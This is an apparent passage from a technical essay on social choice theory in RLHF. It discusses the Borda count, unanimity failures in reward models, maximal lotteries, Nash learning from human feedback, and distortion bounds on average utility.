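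The options ranked between x and y are worth counting because they can reveal how strongly a voter prefers x to y. Suppose a voter attaches some value to each of three options, x, y and z, and an observer has no reason to expect any option to be worth more than another. If z falls between x and y, x and y have the highest and lowest values. If z falls outside, either x or y has the middle value, so the gap between them is smaller. With values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected gap is a half when z is in between and a quarter when it isn't.

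Maskin then proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified independence along with several milder conditions, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. The core of the proof uses a majority cycle, in which a third of voters rank x, y, z, a third rank z, x, y, and a third rank y, z, x. By symmetry, all three options must tie. Two-thirds of these voters put x one place above y, and one-third put y two places above x. For x and y to tie, a two-place lead must count twice as much as a one-place lead, as it does under the Borda count.

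The theorem assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend it to finite electorates by adding the condition that small changes in voters' preferences shouldn't affect the result too much. The result also depends partly on the theorem's milder conditions. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, studies other rules compatible with relaxed independence, and Maskin cites one of Gendler's rules that meets every condition except consistency between subgroups of voters.

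The Borda count is also relatively stable in real elections. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) removed each candidate in turn from 1,070 Scottish local elections and measured how much the order of the rest changed. The Borda count was the most stable of the five rules they compared, both in these elections and in synthetic ones. They call this property IIA, but they measure stability under removal. Removing one candidate is also a much milder test than adding many paraphrases.

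In RLHF, the number of responses between R and B depends on what the language model happens to generate. Maskin's argument can still apply, because responses drawn independently from the same model fit the assumption of symmetry rather well, perhaps better than politicians do. On average, more responses between R and B should therefore go with a stronger preference.

But the inference is for an observer who knows only the order of the options. Developers can also read the responses, and ten paraphrases of G between R and B are no more informative than one, yet the Borda count includes all ten. With one wording of each answer, two annotators put R two places above B and three put B one place above R, so R leads by 4 points to 3. With ten wordings of G, the two annotators put R eleven places above B, and R leads by 22 to 3, although nobody's preference between R and B has become stronger.

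The count measures how much of the model's output an annotator would rank between two responses. If a model produces many mediocre answers, the count will inflate every preference for a good answer over a bad one. Weighting responses by their share of the embedding space would remove the effect of paraphrases, but answers that fill a large region of that space may differ little in value. The count is therefore weak evidence of how strongly annotators feel, and Maskin's defence of the Borda count applies only partly to reward models.

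### How reward models can violate unanimity as well

Arrow's theorem allows a rule without a dictator to satisfy unanimity if it gives up independence, and the Borda count is one such rule. Real reward models can violate both conditions because they compute all their scores from the same parameters.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, a linear reward model, which describes each response by a fixed list of features, such as an embedding, and scores it by a weighted sum. They proved that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can score response z above response y even when every annotator prefers y. This can happen even if each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features, which guarantees that some weights would respect the unanimous preference. Training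 on majority labels doesn't solve the problem, because any linear rule that depends only on which response the majority prefers in each pair can fail in the same way.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with one annotator and three responses. With specific numbers, their example has two features per response, where a is (1, 0), b is (0, 0) and c is (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator weights the first feature 0.5 and the second 1, so a is worth 0.5, b is worth 0 and c is worth 0.05, and the annotator ranks them a, c, b.

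The reward model to be fitted has two weights, whose squares must add up to 1. It puts c above b only if the second weight exceeds the first. But a's lead over b equals the first weight, and a's lead over c depends almost entirely on it. The best fit is about (0.998, 0.056), which puts b above c even though the only annotator prefers c. Compared with weights that leave b and c level, these weights add about 0.05 to the loss on that pair and subtract about 0.20 from the loss on the other two pairs combined.

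The limit on the weights is essential here, because without it training could scale up the annotator's own weights until the model ranked every pair correctly with high confidence. With several annotators, disagreement has a similar effect to an explicit limit. A large reward gap between two responses that annotators disagree about raises the training loss whichever response is ranked higher, so the weights can't grow freely. Comparisons that are common or between very different responses then influence the weights most, and the learned reward can contradict a unanimous preference between two similar responses.

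Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail even with a more flexible model, when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable bounds on its parameters. Three voters and two features are enough to produce a failure. The counterexamples need more responses as the model grows, and a model with enough freedom for a given set of responses would reproduce the Borda count and respect unanimity. But language models can always generate more responses. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deep networks and transformers of fixed size. All their proofs keep the embedding fixed, whereas developers often train it along with the rest of the reward model.

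Hollender and Kraiczy also have in mind an application in which the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than hundreds of annotators. Hundreds of annotators rarely all agree, so violations of unanimity may seem to matter little in practice. A few principles may well agree on a pair, and a violation then means that a response that is both less helpful and more harmful earns the higher reward.

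### Repairs for linear reward models

Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule that avoids the failure. It builds the collective ranking from the top, each time adding the eligible response with the most majority wins. A response is eligible only if some set of weights would rank it next, after those already placed, while respecting every unanimous preference. The rule also follows the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a ranking that a linear model can produce. It requires that some set of weights can respect all the unanimous preferences at once.

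Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training and change the data. Subtracting one response's features from another's gives a vector. They prove that a linear fit respects unanimity if the vectors in the data are spread evenly over all directions and have equal length, provided at least two voters differ. Even coverage of directions isn't enough when lengths vary, and the fit can still go against consistent majorities. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly is much harder in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. As with clones, what counts as even also depends on the embedding.

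*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026) presents an algorithm that makes no assumptions about the voters or the data. It adds a separate correction to each response's linear score and searches for the smallest total correction that puts every pair the voters agree on unanimously in the right order, while keeping as many majority preferences as it can after breaking any cycles. The algorithm still violates Arrow's independence, because a third response can determine which majority preference it drops from a cycle.

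These corrections exist only for responses in the data, so they can't help score new ones. A second version of the algorithm also penalises pairs that the weights alone get wrong, and developers then use just the weights. This version no longer guarantees unanimity, but it keeps violations rare. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, an experiment in which groups of five people ranked AI-written statements on a topic they were deliberating. Across 500 questions with four statements each, the weights reversed 0.44% of unanimous preferences and 1.72% of other majority preferences. A linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.24% and 22.71%. These figures cover only the statements used in fitting, whereas a reward model mainly scores responses that nobody has ranked.

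## Since 2025: lotteries and strength of preference as ways around the theorem

The weighted fits and corrected linear models give each response one score, so Arrow's theorem still applies. A method can avoid the theorem by returning something other than a ranking, such as a probability for each response, or by starting from richer information than rankings, such as how strongly people prefer one response to another. Most of the RLHF results on both approaches date from 2025 and 2026.

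### What a single score cannot fit

A reward model turns a response into a list of features, its representation, and then scores the features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) compares such a model with an ideal predictor that predicts every pairwise preference share exactly. It splits the model's extra loss into two parts. One part comes from features too coarse to tell responses apart. The other, called the agreement cost, comes from preferences that no set of scores can match.

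Their example is again a majority cycle among three responses, with each comparison decided two to one. If the features can't distinguish two of the responses, the model wrongly predicts an even split between them. Finer features remove that error but expose the cycle, which no scores can fit.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer representation can make a model worse. In their experiments, which included three real preference datasets, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. But a model with finer features can ignore the extra detail, so with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, its best fit can't be worse than a coarser model's. The intermediate optimum must therefore come from limited data, restrictions on the scores, or imperfect training. The agreement cost doesn't come from any of these, and more data won't remove it.

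### A lottery that no other lottery beats

Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984, don't need scores. They start from majority margins. M(x, y) is the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. For the five annotators whose Borda winner was R, the margins are:

| | against R | against B | against G |
|---|---|---|---|
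| R | 0 | −1 | +5 |
| B | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| G | −5 | −1 | 0 |

A lottery p gives each response x a probability p(x). Its expected margin against another lottery q is the sum of p(x) q(y) M(x, y) over all pairs (x, y), and p is maximal if this sum is nonnegative for every q.

The maximal lottery is also an optimal strategy in a two-player game. The players secretly choose responses x and y, and the second pays the first M(x, y). Because the game is symmetric, John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixed strategy that at least breaks even on average against every opponent. In the table, B beats both rivals, so the maximal lottery always returns B. In the three-annotator cycle, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and the lottery picks each colour with probability one third.

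In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, the players in the game are language models. The payoff is the chance that a random annotator prefers one policy's response to the other's, and the goal of training is to find the policy whose worst-case chance is highest. With n annotators, the share who choose x over y is 1/2 + M(x, y)/(2n) if indifferent annotators choose at random. Adding a constant to the payoffs and rescaling them doesn't change the best strategy, so the solution is the maximal lottery. A penalty for drifting from the starting model shifts the solution somewhat.

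In practice the model plays against itself. In the version Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, it generates several responses, and each one's reward is its average win rate against the others. This is a Borda count in which the competing responses come from the current model instead of a fixed dataset. If the model starts with equal shares of R, B and G, R has the highest win rate and G the lowest. The model therefore produces G less and less, and once G's share falls below 20%, B's win rate overtakes R's.

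### Brandl and Brandt's theorem

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, which *Econometrica* published in 2020, proved that maximal lotteries satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions. Individuals and the group now have preferences between lotteries. Brandl and Brandt require these preferences to be continuous, so that tiny changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference, and convex, so that mixing lotteries preserves it. They add a technical symmetry condition. The rule must then satisfy three conditions:

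- Independence: for any set of options, the collective preferences between lotteries over that set depend only on individuals' preferences between those lotteries.
- Unanimity: if everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers p, so does the group.
- Anonymity: exchanging people's names changes nothing. This is stronger than having no dictator.

With at least five options and a sufficiently varied range of possible preferences, exactly one rule works. It ranks lottery p above lottery q when p has a positive expected majority margin against q, and its top-ranked lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

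The lottery approach gives up transitivity, so the group may still prefer R to B, B to G and G to R. Brandl and Brandt argue that a group needs a best choice more than it needs a complete ranking, and that continuity and convexity are enough to guarantee a best lottery.

The theorem also restricts individual preferences. People may rank the options in any order, but between two lotteries they must prefer the one more likely to give the option they like better when each is drawn once. Someone who ranks a, b, c must prefer a two-thirds chance of a and a one-third chance of c to getting b for certain, however bad c is. Few people would prefer that lottery if a were an excellent medical answer, b an adequate one and c a dangerous one. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people do choose this way, but the theorem applies only if everyone does. If people may instead weigh outcomes by how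 much they care about them, as expected utility theory assumes, no rule meets the three conditions.

Their independence condition also applies only to sets of lotteries that result from deleting options. If it had to hold for arbitrary convex sets of lotteries, the rule would violate it, and the theorem would become another impossibility result.

### Adding and removing a colour

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using one prompt that asked for its favourite colour. For each test they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and a simulated annotator. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with self-play.

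When the five annotators' options were only red and blue, both models almost always answered blue. When green was added, the RLHF model answered red almost every time, while the self-play model still answered blue. On the three-annotator cycle, the self-play model returned each colour about a third of the time, and the RLHF model chose green. These results match the theory's predictions, although the comparison was slightly uneven because self-play looked up the vote shares in the data while RLHF had to learn a reward model.

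Maura-Rivero and colleagues present the switch to red as a violation of IIA, but they test whether the choice stays the same when an alternative is removed, which is different from Arrow's independence. A maximal lottery passes this test easily because blue beats every rival by majority and still does after a rival is removed. Any rule that always picks such a winner, including Copeland's, would also pass.

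The three-annotator cycle is a harder case. With all three colours available, the lottery assigns each a probability of one third. Without G, it assigns R a probability of one, because Ana and Bob prefer R to B. B's probability falls from one third to zero even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

This doesn't contradict Brandl and Brandt's theorem. Among lotteries that use only R and B, the group prefers those with more R whether or not G exists, which is all that independence requires. When G is available, the best lottery is the even three-way split. Deleting G makes that lottery impossible, and independence doesn't require its replacement to keep R and B in the same proportion. Brandl and Brandt do show that a best lottery remains best after the deletion of an option to which it gave zero probability. But G had a one-third chance of being chosen, so it is hard to call irrelevant.

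The probabilities can also shift when the options stay fixed. In a three-way cycle, each colour's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose there are nine annotators, and three share Ana's ranking, three Bob's and three Carla's, so that every margin is 3. One annotator with Ana's ranking then moves G from last place to second, above B. The margin of B over G drops to 1, and the lottery changes from 1/3 for each colour to 1/7 for R, 3/7 for B and 3/7 for G. B is now three times as likely as R, although no one has changed their order of R and B. B's probability also rose because an annotator moved it down. The annotators still collectively prefer R to B, but users of the model would see only the probabilities.

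Maximal lotteries cope better with paraphrases than the Borda count does. Ten more wordings of G would not change the five annotators' result, because B would beat each wording. But Halpern and colleagues point out that this protection covers only exact duplicates, and near-duplicates can change the lottery however close they are. Suppose B beats R by 50.1% to 49.9% and so has all the probability. If a slightly better wording of R were added and beat both B and R by the same margin, it would get all the probability instead.

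### What comparable utilities would change

Maximal lotteries don't account for how strongly people feel, so 51% with a mild preference outvote 49% who strongly hold the opposite preference. The other way to get around Arrow's theorem is to use strength of preference.

Suppose each annotator gives every response a number, its utility, on a scale that means the same for everyone. Ranking responses by average utility is complete and transitive, respects unanimity and has no dictator. The order of x and y depends only on their own utilities, so a third response z can't affect it. The rule still violates Arrow's independence as he wrote it, because two populations can rank x and y identically but differ in how strongly they prefer one to the other, and the averages can then put x and y in a different order for each population. But that difference comes from how people feel about x and y, which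 is a much better reason for the order to change than a change of opinion about z.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that measuring each person's utility does not avoid Arrow's theorem unless the scales can be compared between people. Without this comparability, each scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and rescaling one person's numbers must not affect the collective ranking. But rescaling can turn the utilities of anyone who prefers x to y into 1 for x and 0 for y. If the ranking of x and y may use only each person's utilities for x and y, it can therefore depend only on who prefers which, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

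Rescaling everyone's values to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, one person values three options at 1, 0 and 0, and another values them at 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option has the higher total, 4/3 to 1. If the first person's values become 1, 1/2 and 0, the second option wins by 3/2 to 4/3. That change could happen only because the first person came to dislike the third option more, which stretched the scale. Ratings therefore help only to the extent that different annotators mean roughly the same thing by a 7.

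### How much average utility pairwise choices can lose

Pairwise choices do contain some information about strength of preference, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that person i has a utility u_i(x) between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses x over y with probability

σ(η(u_i(x) − u_i(y))),

where σ is the logistic function and η measures how closely choices follow utilities. (They write β for η.) If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, η is about 4.6.

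The logistic curve flattens out, so a strong preference has less effect on the vote share than it should. Suppose 10% of people value a at 1 and everything else at 0, while 90% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.048. With η at 4.6, every pair splits evenly, even though a has an average utility of 0.1 and the others 0.043. If another response had a's utilities instead, the data would look the same, so no method could identify the best response from one comparison per person. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues likewise found in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that average reward can't be learned from anonymous preferences.

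Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by what a method achieves, in the worst case. Let

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.34 when η is 4.6 and close to η/2 when η is large. With unlimited data but one comparison per person, their bounds are:

| Method | No limit on drift | Limited drift from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
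| Any method | at least D | at least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Standard RLHF | more than D, at most D² | can grow exponentially with η |

At η = 4.6, Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average utility, while RLHF without a limit on drift guarantees only about 18%.

The proof for Nash learning depends on D, which is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where preferences are weak, divided by its average slope from zero to the strongest possible preference. D is therefore the most by which choices can understate a strong preference relative to a weak one. If the policy with the highest average utility had more than D times the Nash policy's average, it would beat the Nash policy more than half the time, even with the greatest possible understatement. This is impossible because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy.

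RLHF has no such protection. In the construction behind the exponential bound, most people like c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Most comparisons involve c, but the starting model almost never produces it. The fitted rewards for a and b then depend mainly on how often each beats c, and the minority's choices can give b a slightly higher reward than a. The limit on drift from the starting model keeps the policy away from c, so it puts nearly all its probability on b, although a has a far higher average utility.

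This case depends on a large mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF does when the two match. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Kazusato Oko and others whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", so the comparison isn't settled.

### What richer feedback can recover

Even when there is only one annotator, who is perfectly consistent, comparisons can leave out how much each prompt matters to that person. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two models, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second. Two people might agree, for example, that one model gives better medical advice and the other writes better birthday poems, but disagree about which model is better overall because they give the prompts different weight. Their comparisons are identical, so no method that uses only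 these comparisons can choose the right model for both.

Disagreement within a prompt is easier to recover. If annotators split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each one. Developers can't distinguish these cases with one answer per person, but two answers on related pairs let them check whether people who favour one side do so consistently. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of preferences. Developers could then maximise average utility or a more egalitarian measure, such as the product of everyone's utilities. The time annotators take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

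These methods still have to compare how strongly different people prefer things. The model of Gölz and colleagues uses the same η for everyone, so in effect it measures each person's utility by how consistently they choose. An annotator who has strong preferences but clicks carelessly then looks the same as one who hardly cares, and collecting more comparisons from each of them won't reveal the difference.
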